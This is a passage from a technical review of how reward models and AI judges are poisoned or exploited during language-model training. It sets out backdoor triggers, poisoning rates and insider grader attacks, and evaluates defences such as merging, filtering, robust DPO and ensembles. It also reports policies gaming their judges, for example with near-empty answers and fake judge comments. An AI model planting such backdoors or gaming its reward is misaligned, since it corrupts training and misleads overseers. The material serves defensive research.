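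Earlier work had shown that poisoned preferences can change a policy in less obviously harmful ways. The RankPoison attack (Wang and colleagues, 2024) made a model's answers longer by altering a small share of the comparisons. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 21 models on data with 3% to 5% of the pairs poisoned. Some attacks made the model mention a company or a political subject, and others made its answers less helpful or truthful. Without the trigger, most models stayed within two percentage points of their clean versions. With it, the average rise in mentions of the chosen subject ranged from under 1 point to about 82 points depending on the model, and larger models were not reliably safer.

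Fu and colleagues also found that paraphrases of a trigger could partly activate the planted behaviour, which they take as a sign of how difficult such attacks are to detect. Partial activation could also help testers, because they may see an effect when they try inputs close to the trigger.

### Poisoned judges

Developers also fine-tune judge models on graded examples, which an attacker can poison. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to grade answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of its training examples. The judge then graded a second model's answers to 80 questions. They had trained this second model to put the trigger in everything it wrote, so the trigger was in the response instead of the prompt.

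The study compared attackers with three levels of access. The first can plant text on web pages that a developer may later collect, but cannot control the grades. The second is a dishonest annotator who controls both text and grades. The third, such as someone who trains the judge and publishes its weights, can also choose which examples to poison.

| Access | Mean grade before | Mean grade after | Top grades after |
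|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Text and grades | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Everything | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

GPT-4o-mini, used for comparison, graded the answers about 1.6 on average. An attacker with full access who poisoned only 1% of the examples still raised the mean grade to about 4.6.

The table covers the most effective type of trigger, a single unusual word. When Tong and colleagues used subtler triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, grades went down slightly for the weakest attacker, who had access only to the text. The 20% inflation that the abstract reports for this attacker therefore applies only to the single-word trigger.

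Some of these judges would not have passed an ordinary test. Tong and colleagues measure clean accuracy as the share of answers to which the judge gives exactly the same grade as GPT-4o-mini. It was 42.5% before poisoning and 45% to 55% afterwards for the three judges in the table, but it fell as low as 23.8% with the subtler triggers. With so few questions, changes of up to about ten points could be chance, but a drop of nearly 19 is harder to attribute to chance. Clean accuracy fell further for a judge that compared two answers, from 79% to 54% with full access and to 44% with access to text and grades, which the paper describes as a slight drop.

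So an attacker has to work to satisfy the first inequality, and a careless one may fail. But developers can notice a drop in performance only if they have something to compare with. A developer who downloads a poisoned judge never sees the clean version and might assume the judge is just a mediocre model.

#### The toxicity judge

Tong and colleagues also poisoned a small Llama-based judge that labels prompts as toxic or safe, again altering 10% of its training data. The paper gives three different figures for how often the poisoned judge labelled triggered prompts as safe: 89% in the abstract, 83.9% in the text and 82.87% in the results table. The table is the best guide because it also gives the figure before poisoning, 45.03%, which means the attack added about 38 points. Clean accuracy was 92.72% before poisoning and 92.74% after, so the ordinary test did not reveal the tampering in this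 case.

The starting figure of 45% is puzzling for a judge with 93% accuracy. Elsewhere the paper defines attack success as how often the judge gives the attacker's desired label, whether or not that label is correct, so some of the prompts may have been safe. If so, 82.87% would not be the poisoned judge's error rate on toxic prompts, though the rise would still show that the trigger worked.

#### Averaging the weights as a repair

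Tong and colleagues propose repairing poisoned judges by merging two of them, averaging their weights. They combined a judge that gave grades with one that compared answers. Both were poisoned, and both started from the same base model, which averaging requires. Averaging is meant to dilute the weight changes that cause the planted error while preserving the ability to judge, which both models need.

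The repair lowered the mean grade from 4.90 to 1.62 for the attacker with full access, and no answer still received the top grade. Clean accuracy rose from 45% to 53.8%. The repair worked nearly as well against the dishonest annotator, lowering the mean grade from 2.96 to 1.60. It failed against the weakest attacker: the mean grade stayed at about 2.4 and clean accuracy dropped from 55% to 35%, which the paper doesn't explain.

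Further training on clean data was a less effective alternative. When the attacker had full access, it lowered the mean grade to 2.79. It also requires data that nobody has tampered with, which the developer may not have.

Merging takes little compute, and the two strongest results are impressive, but Tong and colleagues tested it only with the single-word trigger. It also relies on the planted error differing enough between the two sets of weights for averaging to dilute it. If someone had planted the error in the shared base model, both judges could inherit it, and averaging would then not dilute it. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments on alignment tampering, averaging several reward models trained on the same skewed preferences left the bias fully in place.

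### Filtering the training data

Rando and Tramèr point out that developers can't catch poisoned examples in harmlessness data by searching for harmful prompts and replies before training, because a dataset that teaches a model to refuse has to contain both.

In *Insider Training*, a project at the London research programme LASR Labs, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested less obvious filters. Their attacker works inside the company and controls the grader and some of the training prompts. The grader rewards a student model for short, coherent answers, as the developer wants, but it also secretly rewards praise for a chosen subject, either the United Kingdom or turkeys. The researchers trained the student, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on 500 prompts. When a quarter of the prompts were written to invite mention of the subject, the student chose that subject in over 40% of direct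 comparisons, up from about 20%.

The developer had three filters. The first used GPT-5-mini to look for suspicious themes, the second looked for unusually common words, and the third looked for prompts that differed in meaning from a clean reference dataset. The baseline was to delete a random tenth of the data.

| Filter | Turkeys, 25% poisoned | UK, 25% poisoned | UK, 50% poisoned, existing prompts |
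|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 7% | 23% |
| Word frequency | 32% | 11% | 6% |
| Meaning | 68% | 6% | 11% |

The figures are the shares of poisoned prompts each filter caught. In the last column, the attacker picked suitable prompts from an ordinary public dataset instead of writing new ones. The filters rarely removed clean prompts, except GPT-5-mini, which discarded 16% of them in that last case.

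Turkeys were easier to detect, probably because they appear in only 0.1% of the ordinary dataset's examples, while the United Kingdom appears in 2.2%. An attack is harder to detect when it promotes something people already talk about. Where the filters seemed to weaken the attacks involving the United Kingdom, random deletion weakened them about as much, so Draganov and colleagues can't rule out that some attacks failed by chance.

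Stricter filters can also discard safety data. The researchers set the word-frequency filter to discard 10% of clean prompts, and it discarded 77.6% of a legitimate dataset for teaching refusals. Because the filter detects unusual data, and safety data are unusual, a developer who trusted it could remove the examples that make the model safe.

All three filters examine prompts, not rewards, so they do not correct a compromised grader. After a filter removes 68% of the prompts about turkeys, the grader will still reward praise of turkeys on the remaining 32%, and on any innocent prompt where turkeys come up.

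### Training that tolerates reversed labels

Instead of finding the bad labels, a developer can try to limit what any label can do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, develop this approach for DPO with a simplified type of policy, in which the log-probability of a response depends linearly on a fixed list of its features. For one preference pair, let v be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and let z be how strongly the policy currently favours the preferred response. The pair's contribution to the gradient, which determines the next update, is

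β(σ(z) − 1)v

Reversing the label changes the signs of v and z, and the contribution becomes βσ(z)v. The two contributions differ by βv, which doesn't depend on the state of the policy and has the same size whichever response the label favours. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each reversed label could do, without knowing which labels the attacker reversed.

Their first method removes the K pairs with the greatest potential for damage, where K is the largest number of reversed labels the developer expects. The attacker may still have reversed up to K of the remaining N − K pairs, but together these can shift the average gradient by no more than

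K × δ / (N − K)

where δ is the largest potential damage among the pairs that remain. Removing honest pairs adds an error of its own, for which Yang and colleagues derive a separate bound. A second method gives the risky pairs less weight instead of deleting them.

In the main experiments they reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels. When the attacker had reversed exactly the most damaging pairs, removal cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker was steering towards a particular policy, removal cut it only from 0.130 to 0.118. In that case, both the defence and the comparison method included a penalty for moving far from the starting point.

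The guarantee no longer holds if the developer sets K too low, and setting it too high throws away good data. Yang and colleagues also report that when the attacker reverses fewer labels, the defence can do more harm than the attack. This is a problem for the conditional errors in this section, since Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model with 0.5% of the labels. The measure of success is also poorly suited to these errors, because it averages divergence over ordinary prompts and would barely change if a policy misbehaved only after a rare trigger.

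Yang and colleagues did not test reward models. The same cancellation holds for a reward model that is only a linear layer on top of fixed features, but developers normally train the layers underneath too, which changes the features. Methods designed for accidental label errors may help even less. Fu and colleagues tested one on Llama 2, and poisoning caused an average of 28.6 points of damage, compared with 30.0 for standard DPO.

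### What signatures and provenance records prove

Ordinary computer security offers some protection against tampering. A publisher can compute a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it. This works for a reward model's weights, a preference dataset, or a judge model's written instructions, and it stops an attacker who swaps the file on a download server or edits the instructions after approval.

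A valid signature does not verify how the scorer behaves. If a dishonest annotator poisoned the labels before training, the publisher will sign the corrupted weights in good faith, and the signature will guarantee that every user receives them. The signature is also valid if the publisher is the attacker, as in the full-access case that Tong and colleagues study.

A provenance record goes further back, listing where the data came from, who labelled them, and which code and base model were used in training. It is only as reliable as the people and systems that wrote it, and even an accurate record can describe a poisoned scorer, because the annotator who poisons the data in Rando and Tramèr's scenario is a genuine member of the labelling team. The record is most useful after something has raised suspicion, when a developer can trace one annotator's comparisons, remove them and retrain the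 reward model. Fu and colleagues observe that model owners usually lack a full record of how their preference data were produced, so many developers could not do this today.

### Whether GRPO avoids the problem

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they considered it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". They describe it as scoring responses by a fixed rule, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, instead of using a learned reward model. An attacker therefore has no preference labels to reverse.

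That holds for training with a fixed rule, but the protection comes from the rule, not from GRPO. GRPO accepts rewards from any source, and *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model. If developers use GRPO with a reward model trained on comparisons that someone else poisoned, they are exposed in the same way as with PPO.

Using a judge model also reintroduces the risk. Draganov and colleagues changed a student model's preferences by training it using GRPO with a compromised grader. They tampered with the reward directly, so their result doesn't contradict the narrow claim about preference data. But developers also fine-tune judges on preferences and grades, and Tong and colleagues show that poisoning those examples can corrupt the judge. Neither group tested whether poisoned labels can corrupt a judge and, through it, a policy trained with GRPO.

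Such a test might find that the effect depends on where the trigger is, because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. If the trigger is in the prompt, all the responses in a group share it, and a reversed ranking gives the largest advantage to the most harmful one. If the trigger is in the response, as in the experiments on judges, only one response in the group may contain it. If the judge gives all the others the same low grade, that response receives the largest advantage possible in its group, and the policy becomes more likely to write the trigger again. But the policy has to write the trigger a first time, and if it is a rare word, that may never happen unless someone has also tampered with the data used to train the policy before GRPO.

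## How a policy finds and exploits a scorer's errors

A policy can learn to exploit a scorer that nobody has tampered with. It can come across an over-rewarded response by chance, without any intention to cheat.

### The overoptimisation curve

Researchers had often seen training go wrong in this way before anyone measured it carefully, because tracking true quality takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters instead of human labellers and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold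 score.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how quickly optimisation improves the responses, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, a developer who optimises to four times the best KL divergence loses the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it with up to 60,000.

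Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a policy selected for high proxy scores would still improve, though by less than the proxy score suggests. If the noise varied as much as the gold score, each point gained on the proxy would include half a point of real improvement.

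Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more preference data generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large.

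The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, but it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, and finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

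How far to optimise depends on how much preference data the developer has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the possible gain in an idealised model where the gold scores of different responses are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ × sqrt(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread of the gold scores. With 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000), the logarithm is 7.6, so a divergence above 7.6 cannot raise the highest possible gain. With a million, the logarithm is 14.5. A thousand times as much data raises the highest possible gain by only 38%, from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

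Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. The ceiling levels off and never falls, so it limits how much the data can help but doesn't predict the size of the later decline.

Both experiments measure success with another reward model, which has its own errors. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

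### Near-empty answers

A falling curve doesn't show what the policy has started to write. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run in which the judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, could compare each response with a reference answer. The policy's responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply. It had stopped solving problems and was producing only stock phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge kept marking correct.

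Zhao and colleagues submitted ten near-empty responses, each just punctuation or an introductory phrase, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
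| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, fine-tuned as a grader | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same with extra examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last column gives the rate for the most successful response on the question set where it worked best. Even when the average rate is low, a policy can exploit the scorer with a single response that has a high rate.

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen would have passed an ordinary test, because its agreement with human graders on real answers was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary test sets contain hardly any near-empty answers, so they don't reveal this error, just as they don't reveal a planted one.

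These judges date from 2025 or earlier. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 kinds of degenerate answer on two Qwen models released in 2026. The 27-billion-parameter model accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems. The 35-billion-parameter model rejected nearly all of them but accepted one on 84.7% of problems.

#### Retraining the judge

The last row of the table shows the results of the fix Zhao and colleagues propose. They retrained the judge on 160,000 graded answers from earlier work and 20,000 new negative examples. To make the negative examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write solutions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually announces a method without carrying it out. They removed any overlap with the ten test responses, so the judge had to generalise to them. It did so almost perfectly, and its agreement with human graders was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

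The new examples explain only part of the improvement. Another group had already fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 answers, and that grader accepted 1.1% of the near-empty responses, down from 12.6% before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned graders used their own prompts, which may account for some of the difference. The extra examples mattered more for the worst case, cutting it from 11.5% to 2.9%. A 32-billion-parameter judge retrained in the same way did slightly worse, at 0.8% on average and 5.4% at worst.

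Zhao and colleagues consider the retrained judges safe to use in training. The false-positive rates support this for near-empty answers, but a policy under training could still find another kind of response that the judge over-rewards.

Simpler remedies had mixed results. Using a larger judge did not always help. Within the Qwen family, the false-positive rate was lower at 7 to 14 billion parameters than at 32 or 72 billion. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but its agreement with human graders was barely above chance. Letting the judge reason before answering and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

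Removing the question, so that the 72-billion-parameter judge saw only the response and the reference answer, cut its error rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often can't grade those answers without the question.

### Which error the policy exploits first

A judge may have a dozen flaws like these, but a policy usually learns to exploit only one or two. Which ones depends on each flaw's false-positive rate and on what the policy writes, because the policy can be rewarded for a flaw only if it produces outputs that trigger it.

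Lyu and colleagues propose a simple way to predict, before training begins, how often a judge will reward each known kind of flawed response. The developer submits examples of each kind to the judge and records how often the judge accepts them. The developer then samples the starting policy a few thousand times and counts how often it produces each kind. The product of these two rates is the exposure. Multiplying the exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the number of times per step that the judge will reward the flaw at the start of training.

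Suppose the policy produces 256 responses per step. It produces one kind of flawed response 2% of the time, and the judge accepts 61% of those. The policy produces a second kind 0.5% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of those.

first flaw: 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewarded responses per step

second flaw: 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2 rewarded responses per step

The policy should exploit the first flaw before the second, although the judge accepts the second more often. Lyu and colleagues tested two patterns with these acceptance rates, and the policy did exploit the one with the lower rate first.

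The same arithmetic also gives a rough estimate of timing. In the main experiments, a pattern took off after the judge had rewarded it between 234 and 804 times. If a pattern needs 400 rewards to take off, the first flaw would take about 130 steps at its starting rate and the second about 350. In practice both would take fewer, because each reward makes the pattern more common. The judge rewarded the winning patterns at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate implied by their exposure.

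#### The experiment

This is hard to test because a small model seldom writes such responses on its own. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 responses that matched any of the 14 known patterns among 174,760 from their starting policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. A given judge thus faced the same pattern at three frequencies, while the judge's false-positive rate stayed the same.

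The policy was then trained with GRPO for 300 steps on mathematics problems, with the judge as the only source of reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct. The 36 main runs used seven judges, and three of those runs were controls with no planted patterns.

The policy learned to exploit the scorer's errors in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to increase sharply was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. None of the controls showed any exploitation.

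Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether the policy exploits a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a pattern that the policy exploited had a higher exposure than one it didn't in 97% of comparisons. The figure for the false-positive rate alone was 94%, so a developer who can only test the judge still learns a lot.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Predictions based on accuracy were right 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. For example, one verifier scored 97.9% for accuracy, and the model it was fine-tuned from scored 93.3%. The policy exploited the verifier in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the original model in only one.

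In the main runs, the planted answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, which is far from natural, so Lyu and colleagues also ran six smaller tests. Each used two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors would predict different winners, and exposure predicted the actual winner in all six tests.

#### Why hard problems matter

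All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the starting policy solved in only one or two of eight attempts. No pattern spread on easy problems, even with three times the exposure of the first flaw in the example. The judges accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns on both hard and easy problems. The difference arises because GRPO gives an accepted response a larger advantage when few others in its group succeed.

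A flawed response also gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. Take the first flaw again, with its acceptance rate of 0.61. On hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21% of all responses, each attempt at the flaw has an average advantage of about

(0.61 − 0.21) / sqrt(0.21 × 0.79) = 0.98

On easy problems, the judge accepts about 64% of responses and the same calculation gives −0.06, so the policy does slightly better by answering the question. Adding this correction to the exposure score raised its success rate in the same comparisons from 97% to 99%. The two groups of problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

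#### Patches and later takeovers

Blocking the flaw a policy is most likely to exploit may delay exploitation only briefly. In four further runs, a simple rule rejected one of the patterns. In the two runs where it blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, exploitation moved to another pattern and started only 10 and 20 steps later. Exposure correctly identified the pattern the policy then exploited in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none.

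Exposure predicts only the first flaw that the policy exploits, because it depends on how often the starting policy writes each pattern. In the example, once the first flaw fills most of every group, the average acceptance rate climbs towards 0.61. A response with the first flaw then has little advantage over the rest of its group, but one with the second flaw, which the judge accepts at a rate of 0.90, has a clear advantage. The second flaw can then replace the first if the policy still writes it occasionally. In three of the four small tests where the first pattern to spread had the lower false-positive rate, the other pattern replaced it between 10 and 130 steps later. In the fourth, the policy no longer produced the other pattern, so the first remained dominant.

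A developer who measures exposure only once, before training, will therefore miss flaws that become dangerous later. The method also covers only patterns that someone has thought to list, and a larger policy might find others. The evidence all comes from one small model on problems with whole-number answers. It is still unknown how often flawed responses of this kind arise when no one plants them, and whether exposure still predicts the winner in those cases.

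### The capability gap or the judge

How much a policy exploits a judge's errors depends on both models, but it is unclear whether a stronger policy would exploit the same judge more. One view is that exploitation depends on the gap in ability between the two. If so, a judge that works well today would fail once the policy became sufficiently more capable, and developers would have to improve the judge with every new model. The other view is that exploitation depends on the judge's quality, so a reliable judge would stay reliable for a stronger policy.

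#### A judge weaker than the policy

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), supports the gap view. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model supplies the reward. The researchers trained a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge solved about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

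The policy's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also tracked the correct answers less and less closely. The policy had learned to write in an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

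When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it faster. They describe reward hacking as a problem that "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". But they kept the policy the same, so weakening the judge both lowered its quality and widened the gap between it and the policy. We can't tell from this result whether the gap or the judge's lower quality made exploitation faster.

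Their main subject is debate training, a remedy that uses the policy's own abilities. The same model acts as both solver and critic. The critic sees the solution, argues that it is wrong, and earns the share of the judge's votes that the solver loses. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers directly, and it did not collapse afterwards. The weakened judge benefited from a further round in which the solver replied to the critic.

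Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to solutions, so slower training may explain part of the stability, although it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak. The critic can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it soon won almost every debate by being long-winded.

#### Separating the two explanations

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate the two explanations by varying the policy as well as the judge. Wang trained 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policies on school arithmetic against judges from several model families, in 12 combinations. The judges saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. Wang measured a judge's quality by how often it scored a correct answer above a wrong one, and the gap between judge and policy by how far that figure exceeded the policy's accuracy, with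 both figures on a logarithmic scale.

In most of the combinations, the judge is the stronger model, so a larger gap means a larger lead for the judge. If the gap view is right, a judge with a larger lead should take longer to fool. Before running most of the experiment, Wang picked two pairs of combinations where the judge with the larger lead was the worse judge. In the table, "fooled" is the share of its initial resistance to wrong answers that the judge has lost, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the judge accepts every wrong answer).

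| Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Steps until 0.5 fooled | Fooled late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, the policy exploited the judge with the larger lead sooner and to a greater extent. In the first pair, the smaller policy reached the halfway mark against the 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times faster than the larger policy did against the 7-billion-parameter judge.

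Even the better judge accepted many wrong answers, and these did not resemble the near-empty ones. In one, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1. A filter for degenerate text would not catch an answer like this, because only the final sum is wrong.

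#### Whether the policies learned anything

The policy's average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations, while the judges accepted more and more of its answers. Accuracy fell sharply with the weakest judges. The smaller policy's accuracy dropped from 33% to 9% with one judge and to 2% with another.

Accuracy may have stayed flat because the training was too short to improve it. As a control, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, so the training was able to improve it. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the judges can't be attributed to them.

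The contrast is modest even for the larger policy. Its best average gain under a judge was 3.7 points, and one run reached 8.5, but these are the highest of many measurements on only 200 problems. The control had only two runs per policy.

#### What twelve combinations can't settle

Across all 12 combinations, better judges ended up less fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 and a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could well be zero. But the interval for the difference between the two correlations also reaches zero, so the data do not show that the judge's quality is the better predictor. Neither correlation with the speed of exploitation was clearly different from zero. Wang notes that these intervals are too narrow, because many combinations share a judge or a policy.

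The two pairs are more persuasive, but each compares a smaller policy with a larger one, and policy size may itself matter. A judge's size is also a poor guide to how easily it can be fooled. The same small policy ended up fooling three judges from different families at rates of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, though all three had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

These experiments barely test the case Kenton and colleagues care about, where the policy is clearly more capable than the judge. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different generation of models. It solved 58.5% of the problems and the policy solved 61%, so the two were nearly equal. Exploitation began about as quickly with this judge as with one the same size as the policy.

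Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy overoptimised no faster than a smaller one, which also counts somewhat against the gap view. But they compared only two policies, both weak by current standards. A more decisive test would train a series of policies against one fixed judge, ranging from much less capable than the judge to much more capable. If the gap matters, exploitation should speed up as the policies become more capable than the judge.

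## Combining several reward models

A policy learns to exploit the errors of the scorer used to train it. If a developer uses several reward models, a harmful reply that one of them scores far too highly may still score poorly with the others. An ensemble is a group of reward models, called members, with a rule for combining their scores into a single reward.

Write r₁ to r_k for the scores that k members give to one response. The usual rules are

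mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

median = the middle score when the scores are in order

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily to penalise disagreement. Coste and colleagues call the minimum "worst-case optimization" and the penalised mean "uncertainty-weighted optimization". Some researchers instead subtract the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

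### Five members, one of them tampered

Suppose a developer downloads five reward models from different publishers, and one of them has a planted error. On a prompt with the trigger, all five score a refusal +1. The four honest members score a harmful reply −2, and the tampered one scores it +14. The mean for the harmful reply is

(4 × (−2) + 14) / 5 = 1.2

The refusal gets 1 under every rule because all five members score it 1. The harmful reply wins under the mean, with 1.2, although four members score it three points below the refusal. Its minimum and median are both −2. Its variance is about 41, so its penalised mean with λ = 0.1 is 1.2 − 4.1 = −2.9.

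A lead of 0.2 is enough for best-of-n to choose the harmful reply whenever it is among the samples. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, the same lead multiplies the reply's odds by only 1.5. But averaging doesn't limit how far one member can move the result. If the tampered member gave the reply +29, the mean would be 4.2 and the odds would rise about 600-fold.

The table shows the combined score of the harmful reply as more members are tampered with.

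| Rule | One tampered | Three tampered | Five tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 7.6 | 14 |
| Minimum | −2 | −2 | 14 |
| Median | −2 | 14 | 14 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | −2.9 | 1.5 | 14 |
| Mean − standard deviation | −5.2 | −0.2 | 14 |

With three tampered members, the median fails because the middle score is a tampered one. The penalised mean also fails, though narrowly. With λ = 0.1, one tampered member can raise a reply's score by at most 0.6 points, because a more extreme score also increases the penalty. Two that give the same score can add up to 1.7 points and three can add up to 3.75, and the harmful reply here needs just over 3 to overtake the refusal. The minimum works as long as one member is untampered. When all five are tampered with, they give the same score, so the variance is zero and no rule helps.

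### When one member scores the refusal too low

The minimum looks like the safest rule in this table only because the tampered member scored the refusal +1, as the others did. Preference training doesn't guarantee that. A tampered member that scored the refusal −19 and the harmful reply −6 would have the same 13-point preference for the harmful reply and the same Bradley-Terry loss. Those scores would then be the minimums, so a single tampered member would make the rule favor the harmful reply.

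Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, raise this problem for honest members. If each member's scores have a different zero, the median and the minimum become meaningless. Their remedy is an extra term in the training loss,

η × (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

where η is a small positive number. The term pushes the two scores of each pair to lie equally far above and below zero, so that all members share a common zero.

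The remedy works for untampered members, but a tampered member can still make the ensemble's minimum score favor the harmful reply. If the term had its full effect on the pair in the example, the untampered members would score the refusal +1.5 and the harmful reply −1.5, while the tampered member would score them −6.5 and +6.5. The minimum would then be −6.5 for the refusal and −1.5 for the harmful reply.

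| Rule | Refusal | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | −6.5 | −1.5 |
| Median | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | −1.1 | −0.9 |

Only the median still prefers the refusal. The variance penalty no longer helps because the members' scores vary equally for both replies, so the penalty cancels out. A majority vote, in which each member only picks the better reply, would also choose the refusal, by four to one, because it ignores the size of a member's scores and the zero point of its scale.

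An uncompromised member can accidentally veto a good reply in the same way. Suppose four members score a correct medical answer +3, and the fifth, which handles the language badly, scores it −4. The minimum is −4, so a policy trained on it learns to refuse, which earns +1. The penalised mean is 0.8, slightly below the refusal's score, while the mean of 1.6 and the median of 3 are both above it. Adding members makes vetoes more common. If each member independently marks down 5% of good replies, about 23% of good replies will get a low score from at least one of five members.

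### Experiments with honest members

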